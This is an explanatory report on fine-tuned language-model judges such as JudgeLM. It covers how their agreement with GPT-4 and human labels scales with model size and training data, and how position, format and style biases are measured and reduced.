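# Position, format and knowledge biases in fine-tuned judge models, and whether scaling improves their ratings

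## Fine-tuned judges and how their ratings are checked

A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained on examples of judgments to rate other language models' answers or say which of two answers is better. Researchers use such judges to rank models, and developers use similar models to help train new ones. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) is the best-known study of how these judges change with size. The researchers trained judges of three sizes on verdicts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Larger judges with more training data agreed with GPT-4 more often. The judges' verdicts also depended on things that should not matter, such as which answer came first.

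Model judges are needed for questions without a single right answer. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but not a travel blog post. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), notes that older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, do badly on open-ended writing. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two models answer a question about a band that has released two albums: how many would it have produced with two more? One model answers "4", and the other breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The reference text is a full sentence that includes the band's name, so ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, gives the correct answer 0.00 and the fragment 0.30. JudgeLM gave the correct answer 10 and the fragment 1.

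Human raters would get this right too, but they are slow and cost money. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues paid their raters, mostly graduate students, about a dollar per question. Zhu and colleagues spent about 4,000 dollars on 100,000 training examples labelled by GPT-4, or about four cents each.

### Kinds of judge

The easiest judge to set up is a general model prompted with the question, the answers and instructions for rating, with its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning a judge takes more work. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for doing it. Users of a commercial model may be sending private text to an outside firm, and its ratings are hard to reproduce because the model is opaque.

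A more basic reason to fine-tune small models is that they judge poorly without it. Zheng and colleagues first prompted Vicuna-13B, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Depending on the prompt, it gave the same verdict in both orders of the answers on only 11 to 16 percent of pairs, and 23 to 79 percent of its outputs did not follow the required format. They then trained it on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. After training, its verdicts were consistent on 65 percent of pairs. Its format errors also disappeared, but not because it judged better, since they had replaced free text with a fixed choice between A, B and tie. However, training also eliminated format errors when Zhu and colleagues kept text output. Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores on 77 percent of their test questions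 before training and on none afterward.

Judges also differ in their output. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates generative judges, which write their verdict as text, from discriminative judges, which output only a number for each answer. JudgeLM is a fine-tuned generative judge, though its text begins with numbers. Discriminative judges mostly serve as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Because these discriminative judges read one answer at a time, the order of the answers can't affect their ratings, and Zhou and colleagues leave out the position test for all seven that they examined.

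Judges also differ in where their training labels come from. Some developers use human votes, and others use a stronger model, called the teacher. Both sources introduce bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on human labels inevitably inherit the annotators' biases and inconsistencies. GPT-4, the teacher for JudgeLM, changed its verdict on about 14 percent of JudgeLM's test pairs when the two answers swapped places.

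### The making of JudgeLM

Zhu and colleagues began with 105,000 seed tasks, each a question or instruction with a reference answer, which is a trusted answer to compare others with. They sampled the tasks from four public datasets after using scripts to remove cases where the reference answer was obviously wrong, irrelevant or harmful. For each task, they collected answers from 11 open models, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, added the reference answer, and drew two answers at random from this pool.

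GPT-4 then gave each answer in a pair one score from 1 to 10, based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Its instructions were to put only the two scores on the first line, to explain them below, and not to let the order of the answers affect the result. GPT-4 did this twice for every task, once without the reference answer and once with it in the prompt. The two judgments differed for most examples, so the reference answer clearly affects GPT-4's judgments.

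Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 of these tasks for training and 5,000 for testing. The two sets share no examples but cover the same 19 categories of question, from writing to law, so the test includes only kinds of question that also appear in training. For the test set, the researchers also recorded their own verdicts without seeing GPT-4's, then compared the two and refined the labels. The test labels are therefore GPT-4's after a human check, and the researchers report the results as agreement with GPT-4.

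The base models were Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues had made Vicuna by further training Meta's LLaMA on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The judges were trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with three passes through the data. The model receives the question and the two answers, sometimes with the reference answer, and learns to reproduce what GPT-4 wrote. The training command that Zhu and colleagues released also turns on two corrections, each with a ratio of 0.5. Swap augmentation exchanges the two answers and their scores, and reference drop removes the reference answer from a random part of the examples.

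Once trained, JudgeLM scores the two answers first and then writes its reasons. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. Because a language model generates text from left to right, reasons written after the scores cannot have influenced them. Zhu and colleagues show a case in which the judge was given the same two answers in both orders. Each time, it gave 8 to the first answer and 6 to the second, and wrote an explanation that fit those scores.

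Giving the rating before the reasons saves time because the judge can skip the reasons. The 7-billion-parameter judge rated 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes on eight graphics processors without reasons, and in 50 minutes with them. Zhu and colleagues also trained a judge that wrote its reasons first. Its agreement with GPT-4 was almost the same (75.5 percent against 75.9), but its position bias was lower.

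### Measuring a judge

The most common measure is agreement:

agreement = pairs on which the verdict matches the label ÷ all pairs

An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows whose labels were compared and whether ties count. Two judges that choose at random between A, B and tie will agree a third of the time, or half the time if ties are excluded. In Zheng and colleagues' first round of questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66 percent of votes with ties included and 85 percent without them. Two humans agreed with each other on 63 percent with ties and 81 percent without.

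This is why one of JudgeLM's headline claims needs care. Zhu and colleagues compare their best figure, just over 90 percent, with the 82 percent agreement between humans reported by Zheng and colleagues. But the 90 percent measures how closely JudgeLM reproduces its teacher model's judgments, while the 82 percent measures how often people agree with each other, on different questions and with ties excluded.

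The remaining measures of position bias need no labels at all. The judge sees each pair twice, first with answer A in front and then with answer B in front. If it picks the same winner both times, or a tie both times, the pair counts as consistent. Otherwise the verdict has moved, and it can only have moved in one of two directions:

consistency = pairs with the same verdict in both orders ÷ all pairs

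lean to the first place = pairs on which each answer does better when it stands first ÷ all pairs

lean to the second place = pairs on which each answer does better when it stands second ÷ all pairs

net position bias = | lean to the first place − lean to the second place |

"Does better" includes partial changes. A verdict that goes from "A wins" to "tie" when A moves to the second position counts as favoring the first position, just as a full reversal does. Zhu and colleagues call the last quantity "delta bias".

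Here is an invented set of ten pairs. The verdicts name the winning answer itself, wherever it stands.

| Pair | Teacher's label | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | consistent |
| 2 | B | B | B | consistent |
| 3 | A | A | A | consistent |
| 4 | B | B | B | consistent |
| 5 | tie | tie | tie | consistent |
| 6 | B | A | A | consistent |
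| 7 | A | A | B | lean to first |
| 8 | A | A | tie | lean to first |
| 9 | B | tie | B | lean to first |
| 10 | B | B | A | lean to second |

With A first, the verdict matches the teacher's label on every pair except 6 and 9, so agreement is 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent. With B first, it matches only on pairs 1 to 5 and pair 9, so agreement falls to 60 percent. Agreement therefore depends on the order in which the judge sees the same answers. The judge prefers the same answer in both orders on 6 of the 10 pairs, so consistency is 60 percent. It picks whichever answer comes first on 30 percent of pairs and whichever comes second on 10 percent, which gives a net position bias of 20 percentage points toward the first place.

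Consistency and the two leans add up to 100 percent here (60 + 30 + 10), as they always do when every output is readable. Three possible verdicts in each of two orders make nine combinations. Three are consistent (A and A, B and B, tie and tie), three lean to the first place (A then B, A then tie, tie then B), and the other three lean to the second, so every pair falls into exactly one group. For JudgeLM's smallest judge with the least training data, the sum is 73.45 + 19.83 + 6.72 = 100, and the net position bias is 13.11. If some outputs are unreadable, the sum is below 100, and Zheng and colleagues report those outputs in a separate column.

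These measures can mislead in a few ways. If two of the four unstable pairs in the example favored the first position and two the second, net position bias would be zero, yet the judge's verdict would still change with the order on 40 percent of pairs. A consistent verdict can also be wrong, as in pair 6, and a judge that always declared a tie would be 100 percent consistent. Consistency depends heavily on how close the answers are in quality, so figures from different test sets are hard to compare. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 was consistent on 65 percent of pairs when both answers came from GPT-3.5, and on 98.8 percent when one came from GPT-3.5 and the other from the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

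For other kinds of bias, Zhou and colleagues introduced the bias sensitivity rate. They take pairs with a known better answer, add or change some irrelevant feature, and count how many correct verdicts the change spoils:

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were correct before the change and wrong after it ÷ verdicts that were correct before the change

JudgeLM-7B, for instance, gave 2,406 correct verdicts on the unaltered pairs, and 763 of them (about 32 percent) became wrong after the change. Dividing by the correct verdicts alone separates bias from plain mistakes, because it excludes pairs the judge got wrong from the start, but the rate therefore misses the 279 verdicts that went from wrong to right. For position, the change moves the better answer from first place to second, so the rate captures a bias toward the first answer but not one toward the second.

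### Three biases, and a confusing name

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues use "format bias" to mean that a judge trained without reference answers performs worse when given one, and a judge trained with them performs worse without one. Knowledge bias refers to wrong verdicts a judge gives because it lacks the relevant facts or relies on false ones.

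Zhou and colleagues use "bias" only for a systematic response to irrelevant features, and they class failures of knowledge or reasoning as errors. Knowledge bias would therefore be an error by their definition. The distinction is sensible, but JudgeLM uses the term "knowledge bias" for its results.

This report uses "format bias" in JudgeLM's narrower sense, which concerns only whether the judge has a reference answer to go by. Much of the literature uses the term for something else. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use it for a preference for answers with lists, bold type, links or emojis, which this report calls "style bias". Zhou and colleagues call a similar preference "beauty bias". Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for bold type. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version 89.5 percent of the time, with ties counted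 as half, whereas an unbiased judge would favour it about 50 percent of the time.

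## How agreement changes with model size and training data

Zhu and colleagues built twelve judges to measure how much model size and training data each contribute to agreement with GPT-4. They trained each of the three Vicuna models (7B, 13B and 33B, for billions of parameters) on 3,500, 10,000, 30,000 or 100,000 of GPT-4's judgments. They left out their bias corrections, and no judge saw a reference answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with the GPT-4 labels on the same 5,000 test pairs, in percent.

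| Judge size | 3,500 examples | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.87 | 78.89 | 81.43 | 83.71 |
| 13B | 80.61 | 83.19 | 84.39 | 85.87 |
| 33B | 85.38 | 87.49 | 88.84 | 90.06 |

Agreement rises with each increase in model size or training data, but model size has the larger effect. The 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples reaches 85.38 percent agreement, while the 7B judge trained on 100,000 reaches 83.71 percent. The gap of 1.67 points is small but probably not due to chance, since a figure near 85 percent on 5,000 pairs has a standard error of about half a point. It might still change if the researchers repeated the training, because they report only one figure for each combination of model size and training data.

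At four cents a label, the 33B judge's 3,500 training examples cost about 140 dollars, and the 7B judge's 100,000 cost 4,000. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times examples, so the 33B judge also needed only about a sixth as much computation. But it was slower at rating. It took 15 minutes to rate the 5,000 pairs without giving reasons, compared with 3 minutes for the 7B judge on the same eight graphics processors.

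At first sight, extra data helps the larger judges less. Going from 3,500 to 100,000 examples adds 7.84 points at 7B but only 4.68 at 33B. However, a judge at 85 percent has less room to improve than one at 76, so it is fairer to count disagreements. The extra data cuts the 7B judge's disagreements with GPT-4 from 24.13 to 16.29 percent of pairs, and the 33B judge's from 14.62 to 9.94. Both are cuts of about a third. Going from 7B to 33B removes 39 percent of the disagreements, with 3,500 examples or with 100,000. A simple formula therefore fits the table:

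disagreement ≈ 24.1% × (parameters ÷ 7 billion)^−0.32 × (examples ÷ 3,500)^−0.12

A power law in model size and number of training examples reproduces all twelve cells to within one point. Doubling the parameters removes about 20 percent of the remaining disagreements, and doubling the training examples removes about 8 percent. Zhu and colleagues do not propose this law, and three model sizes are too few to establish it or to extend it beyond 33B parameters.

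### Agreement with people

GPT-4 produced the labels, so these figures measure how closely each judge reproduces GPT-4's verdicts, including any bad ones. Testing whether larger judges also rate better requires labels from another source.

Zhu and colleagues ran one such test at all three sizes. PandaLM, another fine-tuned judge from 2023, came with a test set of 999 pairs for which people had chosen the winner. The JudgeLM judges rated these pairs without further training. The table below compares the results with those from JudgeLM's own test. Its first column differs slightly from the table above because it shows the finished judges, which the researchers trained with their bias corrections.

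| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 labels (JudgeLM's test) | Agreement with human labels (PandaLM's test) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 81.11 | 65.07 |
| 13B | 84.33 | 68.97 |
| 33B | 89.03 | 75.18 |

Larger judges also agree more with the human labels in PandaLM's test, which is the study's best evidence that they improve at more than imitating GPT-4. Agreement with the human labels rises by 10.1 points from 7B to 33B, compared with 7.9 points for agreement with GPT-4's labels. All three judges score far lower on PandaLM's test, but its questions are different too, so one can't attribute the whole drop to the difference between people and GPT-4.

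With 999 pairs, each agreement figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the change from 7B to 13B is somewhat uncertain, while the change from 13B to 33B is fairly secure. From 13B to 33B, agreement rises by 6.2 points, but recall, the share of pairs with a given label that the judge gets right, rises only from 74.15 to 74.93 percent. If the researchers averaged recall over the three labels with equal weight, as is usual, the 33B judge improved mainly on the more common labels and hardly improved, or even got worse, on the rarest.

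GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 66.47 percent of PandaLM's pairs, 8.7 points below the 33B judge that had learned from it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a specialised student model can surpass its general teacher on some tests. But they took GPT-4's figure from the PandaLM paper instead of running GPT-4, so part of the gap may come from a difference in prompts.

JudgeLM's appendix includes a second comparison with people. It scores every judge against one annotator's verdicts on JudgeLM's own benchmark, whereas the headline comparison of 90 percent with 82 percent does not use a common standard. A second annotator agreed with the first on 79.82 percent of pairs, GPT-4 on 84.48 percent and JudgeLM-33B on 90.72 percent.

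Surprisingly, a judge trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts matches a person better than GPT-4 does. If all three figures cover the same pairs, JudgeLM must have agreed with the annotator and not with GPT-4 on at least 6.24 percent of them (90.72 − 84.48), or at least two-fifths of the pairs on which GPT-4 and the annotator differed. One possible explanation is that some of GPT-4's verdicts are close to random, since its verdicts sometimes change when the answers swap places. From 100,000 examples, JudgeLM can learn the verdict GPT-4 usually gives in similar cases but not its random errors, and that usual verdict may be closer to a person's view than GPT-4's verdict on any one occasion. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

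A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by making fewer random errors, without knowing anything they don't. A higher agreement rate than the second annotator's therefore doesn't make the judge better than a person. Suppose two people share a standard, each departs from it at random on 11.4 percent of pairs, and there are no ties. They agree when both follow the standard or both depart from it, which happens on 0.886² + 0.114² = 79.8 percent of pairs. A judge that always followed the standard would agree with either person on 88.6 percent.

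The appendix result is also weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues don't state how many pairs it covers, and they re-labelled the benchmark themselves, so the annotators were presumably members of their team. The comparison includes only the 33B judge, so it doesn't show how agreement changes with model size.

### Effects of the base model and the kind of data

A larger judge usually starts from a base model that differs in more than size. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the base model by building a 7B judge on LLaMA2-chat, a newer chat model from Meta, instead of Vicuna. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 81.11 to 83.87 percent without reference answers and from 84.08 to 86.60 percent with them. The 13B Vicuna judge reached 84.33 percent without references and 85.47 percent with them, so changing the base model helped about as much as nearly doubling the size.

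Among 7B judges trained on 3,500 judgments, one built on Vicuna agreed with GPT-4 on 75.87 percent of pairs, while one built on the original LLaMA, which is Vicuna without its chat training, agreed on 71.30 percent. Chat training therefore added 4.6 points, about the same as moving from 7B to 13B with 3,500 examples.

These results raise a doubt about the scaling table, because Zhu and colleagues don't report how much text Meta used to pretrain each size of LLaMA. If Meta used more for the 33B model, some of that judge's lead comes from its pretraining data, and the table can't separate that effect from the effect of size. The researchers expect better base models to help where the judges are weakest. Of five kinds of question they examined separately, the 33B judge agreed with GPT-4 least on math (86.45 percent).

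The source of the training labels matters as well as their number. PandaLM, a LLaMA-7B judge trained on 300,000 examples labelled by GPT-3.5, agreed with GPT-4 on 68.61 percent of JudgeLM's test pairs. The same base model reached 71.30 percent after training on 3,500 of JudgeLM's examples, which GPT-4 had labelled. The test favours the second judge because it measures agreement with GPT-4 and covers the same categories of question as JudgeLM's training set.

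### Size in later generative judges

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained newer judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models. Their method supplements ordinary fine-tuning with stages that target bias and inconsistency. They tested the judges on PandaLM's human labels, JudgeLM's test set, and a benchmark of about 1,000 items produced by the same process as their training data. The table shows agreement in percent.

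| Judge size | PandaLM's test | JudgeLM's test | FairJudge's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 71.53 | 71.20 | 62.17 |
| 4B | 69.31 | 75.07 | 67.74 |
| 8B | 76.83 | 78.82 | 71.50 |

Agreement rises steadily with model size on two of the tests. On PandaLM's, the 4B judge scores 2.2 points below the 2B judge, and Yang and colleagues decline to call their results a strictly monotonic trend. They may be too cautious, since the drop amounts to about 22 pairs out of 999, which chance could easily produce. Their other main measure, macro-F1, combines precision and recall and weights the three verdicts equally. It rises with size on all three tests, though on PandaLM's the 4B judge leads the 2B judge by only half a point (62.18 against 61.68).

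Training as a judge affected agreement about as much as model size did. Before this training, the 8B model agreed with PandaLM's human labels on 69.63 percent of pairs. Training added 7.2 points, while going from 2B to 8B added 5.3. On the other two tests, size added more than training did. Among general models that the researchers only prompted to judge, agreement did not clearly rise with size. Qwen2.5-72B reached 72.80 percent on PandaLM's test, but DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 64.76 percent, less than the 2B FairJudge.

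FairJudge-8B also scores slightly higher than 2023's JudgeLM-33B on PandaLM's test, with 76.83 percent against 75.18. Such a small gap means little when the two scores come from different research groups. When Yang and colleagues retested JudgeLM-7B, they got 66.77 percent on PandaLM's test, against the 65.07 that Zhu and colleagues had reported, and 78.00 percent on JudgeLM's test, against the original 81.11. Those differences are about as large as some of the gaps between model sizes. Still, an 8B judge can now match one four times its size on the same human labels.

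Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, training judges on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size for both generative and discriminative judges, on pairs with human preference labels and on four general benchmarks for judges. But the researchers used their debiasing data and methods at every size, so the results do not show whether ordinary fine-tuned judges would improve at the same rate.

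All these judges learn at least partly by imitating written judgments. A newer approach trains the judge to reason before its verdict and rewards it when the verdict is right. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, did this by converting ordinary prompts into judging tasks whose verdicts a program can check. Their judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer for comparison, and recheck whether the answers were correct. J1 outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and, on some benchmarks, DeepSeek's larger reasoning model R1. So a better training method can outweigh a difference in size, at least on those benchmarks.

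Zhou and colleagues kept model size fixed, which makes their comparison cleaner. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about its verdicts, first on examples from a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning. In the version trained without data aimed at biases, agreement rose from 68.3 to 80.4 percent on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and from 37.1 to 53.4 percent on JudgeBench. Both benchmarks were scored by counting a verdict only if it was right in both orders of the answers, so some of the gain may come from verdicts that depend less on order. On the original version of their own test set, which has human preference labels and shows each pair in one order, accuracy rose only from 71.8 to 73.1 percent.

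### Size in reward models

Developers have built reward models at much larger sizes than fine-tuned generative judges, but the early results were mixed. Zhu and colleagues list RewardBench scores for two families of open chat models that can also serve as reward models. Tulu 2 improved from 74.7 at 7B to 76.4 at 13B and 79.0 at 70B. Qwen1.5-Chat scored 72.0 at 7B, 73.4 at 14B and 71.5 at 72B, and its reasoning score fell from 90.4 at 7B to 85.5 at 72B.

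The most informative experiment is by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, who trained Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. The better answer in each pair was the one with more net votes. The models learn through the usual formula for preferences, which turns a difference between two scores r into a probability:

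P(A is better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The training loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the answer labelled as better. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69, and a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one. Wang and colleagues tracked this loss on twelve test sets and found that the effect of scale depended on what each set tested.

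On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent replies that miss the question, the loss fell steadily at every size as training data grew. The 1.5B model did not improve on any of the tests of math, code and knowledge. The 7B model improved slightly on two of them, but its loss rose on harder ones such as GPQA, a set of science questions. The 72B model improved on all of them.

Tests of subjective preference, which included Chatbot Arena votes, ratings by trained annotators, and labels mainly from GPT-4, showed no such trend. More training data did not lower the loss at any size, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. As the models grew and saw more data, their scores depended less on an answer's length and formatting, while the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels still favored longer, more heavily formatted answers.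 When the researchers adjusted statistically for length, lists, headings and bold type, the 72B model beat the 7B model on the human labels but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's. More training data still brought no improvement after this adjustment, which they leave as an open question.

JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and its agreement with GPT-4 rose with both model size and training data. WorldPM was trained on forum votes, so its finding about GPT-4's labels need not contradict JudgeLM's. More capacity and more examples help a model learn the preferences of whoever labelled its training data, but they do not necessarily bring it closer to another labeller's preferences, even when both labellers are trying to pick the more helpful answer.

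Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on smaller preference datasets, without the forum training. As with JudgeLM's table, readers can use the results to compare the effects of model size and training data. The figures are accuracy in percent, adjusted for style. The 7,000 pairs come from HelpSteer2, a dataset labelled by trained annotators, and the 800,000 come from the RLHFlow collection.

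| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.32 | 64.76 | 66.18 | 68.14 |
| Helpfulness (mainly GPT-4 labels) | 74.33 | 77.76 | 78.66 | 79.26 |
| Harmlessness (mainly GPT-4 labels) | 72.73 | 69.42 | 62.86 | 60.47 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.55 | 70.20 | 67.97 | 79.04 |
| Math (RM-Bench) | 70.70 | 72.78 | 76.56 | 87.81 |
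| Attractive but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 78.87 | 83.14 | 83.43 | 87.89 |

With 800,000 training pairs, a tenfold increase in model size adds about 11 points on knowledge and on math, where one answer is correct and the other isn't, but only 2 on Chatbot Arena votes. JudgeLM reports that a large judge trained on little data beats a small one trained on much more. In this table, that holds only for knowledge questions (70.20 against 67.97) and harmlessness. On harmlessness, accuracy falls as model size increases and is lower with the larger dataset. The two datasets differ in content as well as in number of pairs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

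Another of their experiments does isolate the source of the data, by training the 7B model three times, each time on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes was 62.8 percent after training on StackExchange, 60.2 percent after Quora and 55.1 percent after Reddit. The gap between the best and worst forums was 7.7 points, about four times the gain from moving from 7B to 72B on the same kind of votes.

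## Position bias

JudgeLM reads both answers in one prompt, so their order can decide the verdict. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a judge scored the first answer 8 and the second 6, whichever order the answers were in. The request was to categorize lilac, daisy, marigold and chrysanthemum. One answer gives each flower a type, such as "shrub" for the lilac and "annual" for the marigold. The other only repeats the four names under the heading "Flower".

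JudgeLM's explanations changed along with the scores. When the answer with the real categorization came first, the explanation cited its detail and described the other answer as simply listing the flowers. When the bare list came first, the explanation described it as accurate and faulted the better answer for using categories that are rare in the horticultural industry. Each explanation is plausible on its own.

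A little arithmetic separates the effect of content from the effect of order. Suppose the judge favors answer A over answer B by d points on content, and that coming first is worth b points. Then A's lead over B is:

A's lead when A comes first = d + b

A's lead when B comes first = d − b

In the flower case, the real categorization leads by 2 points when it comes first and trails by 2 when it comes second, so d = 0 and b = 2. The judge rated a real answer and a repetition of the question as equal on content, and the 2-point lead came entirely from their order. Leaving ties aside, swapping the two answers changes the winner whenever |b| > |d|. Order therefore matters most when the judge rates two answers as about equally good, even if they are not.

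### Model size and training data

The table below gives the position results for the twelve judges that Zhu and colleagues trained without bias corrections. All figures are percentages of the same 5,000 test pairs, except net position bias, which is in percentage points.

| Judge size | Training examples | Consistency | Lean to the first place | Lean to the second place | Net position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
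| 7B | 3,500 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
| 7B | 10,000 | 78.25 | 17.30 | 4.45 | 12.85 |
| 7B | 30,000 | 80.89 | 14.54 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| 7B | 100,000 | 82.62 | 12.31 | 5.07 | 7.24 |
| 13B | 3,500 | 78.91 | 14.68 | 6.41 | 8.27 |
| 13B | 10,000 | 81.90 | 13.42 | 4.68 | 8.74 |
| 13B | 30,000 | 82.99 | 11.96 | 5.05 | 6.91 |
| 13B | 100,000 | 83.01 | 11.53 | 5.46 | 6.07 |
| 33B | 3,500 | 85.16 | 9.34 | 5.50 | 3.84 |
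| 33B | 10,000 | 86.40 | 8.32 | 5.28 | 3.04 |
| 33B | 30,000 | 87.34 | 7.57 | 5.09 | 2.48 |
| 33B | 100,000 | 87.93 | 6.85 | 5.22 | 1.63 |

From the smallest setting to the largest, bias toward the first position falls by about two-thirds, from 19.83 to 6.85 percent. Bias toward the second position falls only from 6.72 to 5.22 percent, and most of that drop comes with the first few thousand extra training examples. With 100,000 examples, it is 5.07 percent for the 7B model, 5.46 percent for the 13B and 5.22 percent for the 33B, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

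Model size affects position bias more than the amount of training data does, as was also true for agreement. The 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples has a net position bias of 3.84 points, while the 7B and 13B judges trained on 100,000 have 7.24 and 6.07 points. Increasing the 13B judge's training data from 30,000 to 100,000 examples raises its consistency by only 0.02 points.

Net position bias rises at only one step in the table, when the 13B judge goes from 3,500 to 10,000 training examples. Its consistency still improves by 3 points at that step, because its biases toward the first and second positions both shrink. The bias toward the second position shrinks more, so the difference between them grows.

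### Why a small net bias does not mean stable verdicts

The largest judge has a net position bias of only 1.63 points, but 12 percent of its verdicts still change with the order. Because consistency and the two leans add up to 100 percent, the share of unstable verdicts splits into two parts:

verdicts that change = net position bias + 2 × the smaller lean

In the smallest setting, the one-sided part is 13.11 percent and the balanced part is 13.44 percent, for a total of 26.55 percent. In the largest, they are 1.63 and 10.44 percent, for a total of 12.07 percent. The one-sided part falls by 11.48 points and the balanced part by 3.00. Increasing size and data together removed most of the judge's preference for the first position but left most of the changes that cancel out.

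The balanced part exists because b, the value of coming first, can differ from pair to pair. For example, coming second might help an answer that corrects a mistake in the other answer and hurt one that repeats the other's points. If b is positive for some pairs and negative for others, the effects partly cancel out.

Some of the balanced part may come from randomness rather than order. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so a judge can change its verdict even when it sees the same prompt again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. This figure doesn't measure randomness alone, because the experiment also shuffled the order between trials and used answers of similar quality. Still, it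 shows why a test of position bias needs a comparison run in which the order stays the same, which Zhu and colleagues don't report for JudgeLM. Randomness would add equally to both leans, which would fit a lean to the second place that hardly varies with model size.

JudgeLM-33B's results by question type show that low net bias does not guarantee stable verdicts. These figures are for the final judge, trained with the bias corrections and tested without reference answers. On common-sense questions, its net bias is 4.93 points and its consistency is 90.43 percent. On math questions, its net bias is only 0.40 points, but its consistency is 84.08 percent. The test set has about 250 math questions, so about 40 verdicts change when the answers are swapped. Net bias stays low because nearly equal numbers of those verdicts favor the first and second positions, with a difference of only one. Net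 bias alone would therefore make the judge seem more reliable on math, where its verdicts are less stable.

Asking a judge to write its reasons before the scores has a similarly uneven effect. Zhu and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 7B judges trained on 3,500 examples:

| 7B judge | Consistency | Lean to the first place | Lean to the second place | Net position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
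| Scores first | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
| Reasons first | 74.39 | 15.05 | 10.56 | 4.50 |

When the judge writes its reasons before its verdict, net position bias falls by almost two-thirds, but consistency rises by less than one point. Bias toward the first position shrinks by 4.78 points, while bias toward the second grows by 3.84. The change mostly shifts which position benefits, and about a quarter of the verdicts still depend on order. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasons-first judging can alleviate position bias. This is true of the net bias, but it barely helps a user who needs to rely on a single verdict.

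### Where the lean to the first place comes from

JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's verdicts, but it does not seem to have simply copied GPT-4's position bias, because the two favor different positions. On JudgeLM's test pairs, GPT-4 favored the second position 8.10 percent of the time and the first 6.10 percent. The difference of 2 points is nearly four times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. All twelve judges in the scaling table favor the first position, and so does the finished JudgeLM-33B, by 5.55 percent to 3.09 percent.

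The finished 33B judge is also more consistent than GPT-4, at 91.36 percent against 85.82 percent. Even without bias corrections, the 33B judge overtakes GPT-4 after training on 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning therefore did not pass on all of the inconsistency of GPT-4, the teacher model.

Another suspect is the transformer, the type of network behind these judges. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of its operations treat each token separately. Those operations give the same result wherever the token stands. Attention, the step in which a token gathers information from other tokens, does not. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace the effects of order to two components of this step:

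- **Causal attention** lets each token gather information only from tokens before it. In a judge's prompt, the model can therefore read the second answer in light of the first, but not the first in light of the second.
- **Position encoding** tells the attention step where each token stands. The most common method, rotary encoding, tends to weaken attention between tokens that are far apart.

They hypothesize that causal attention favors distant text and rotary encoding favors nearby text. To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They then blocked attention between documents and compared the results with those of a normal run. The effect they attribute to causal attention was mostly larger when the document with the answer came early, and the effect they attribute to rotary encoding generally grew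 as that document moved toward the end. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but finding a fact among 20 documents is a different task from comparing two answers.

They have stronger evidence that order affects the verdict only through these two routes. Their method, PINE, changes both without retraining. It lets each answer draw on the other, and it replaces the answers' positions in the prompt with new ones based on how much attention each answer's content receives. Neither change uses the original order, so if the input to a layer does not depend on the order, its output does not either. Applying this argument to each layer in turn, they prove that the verdict cannot depend on the order. When general models judged pairs of answers to reasoning questions, PINE raised their performance by 8 to 10 percentage points.

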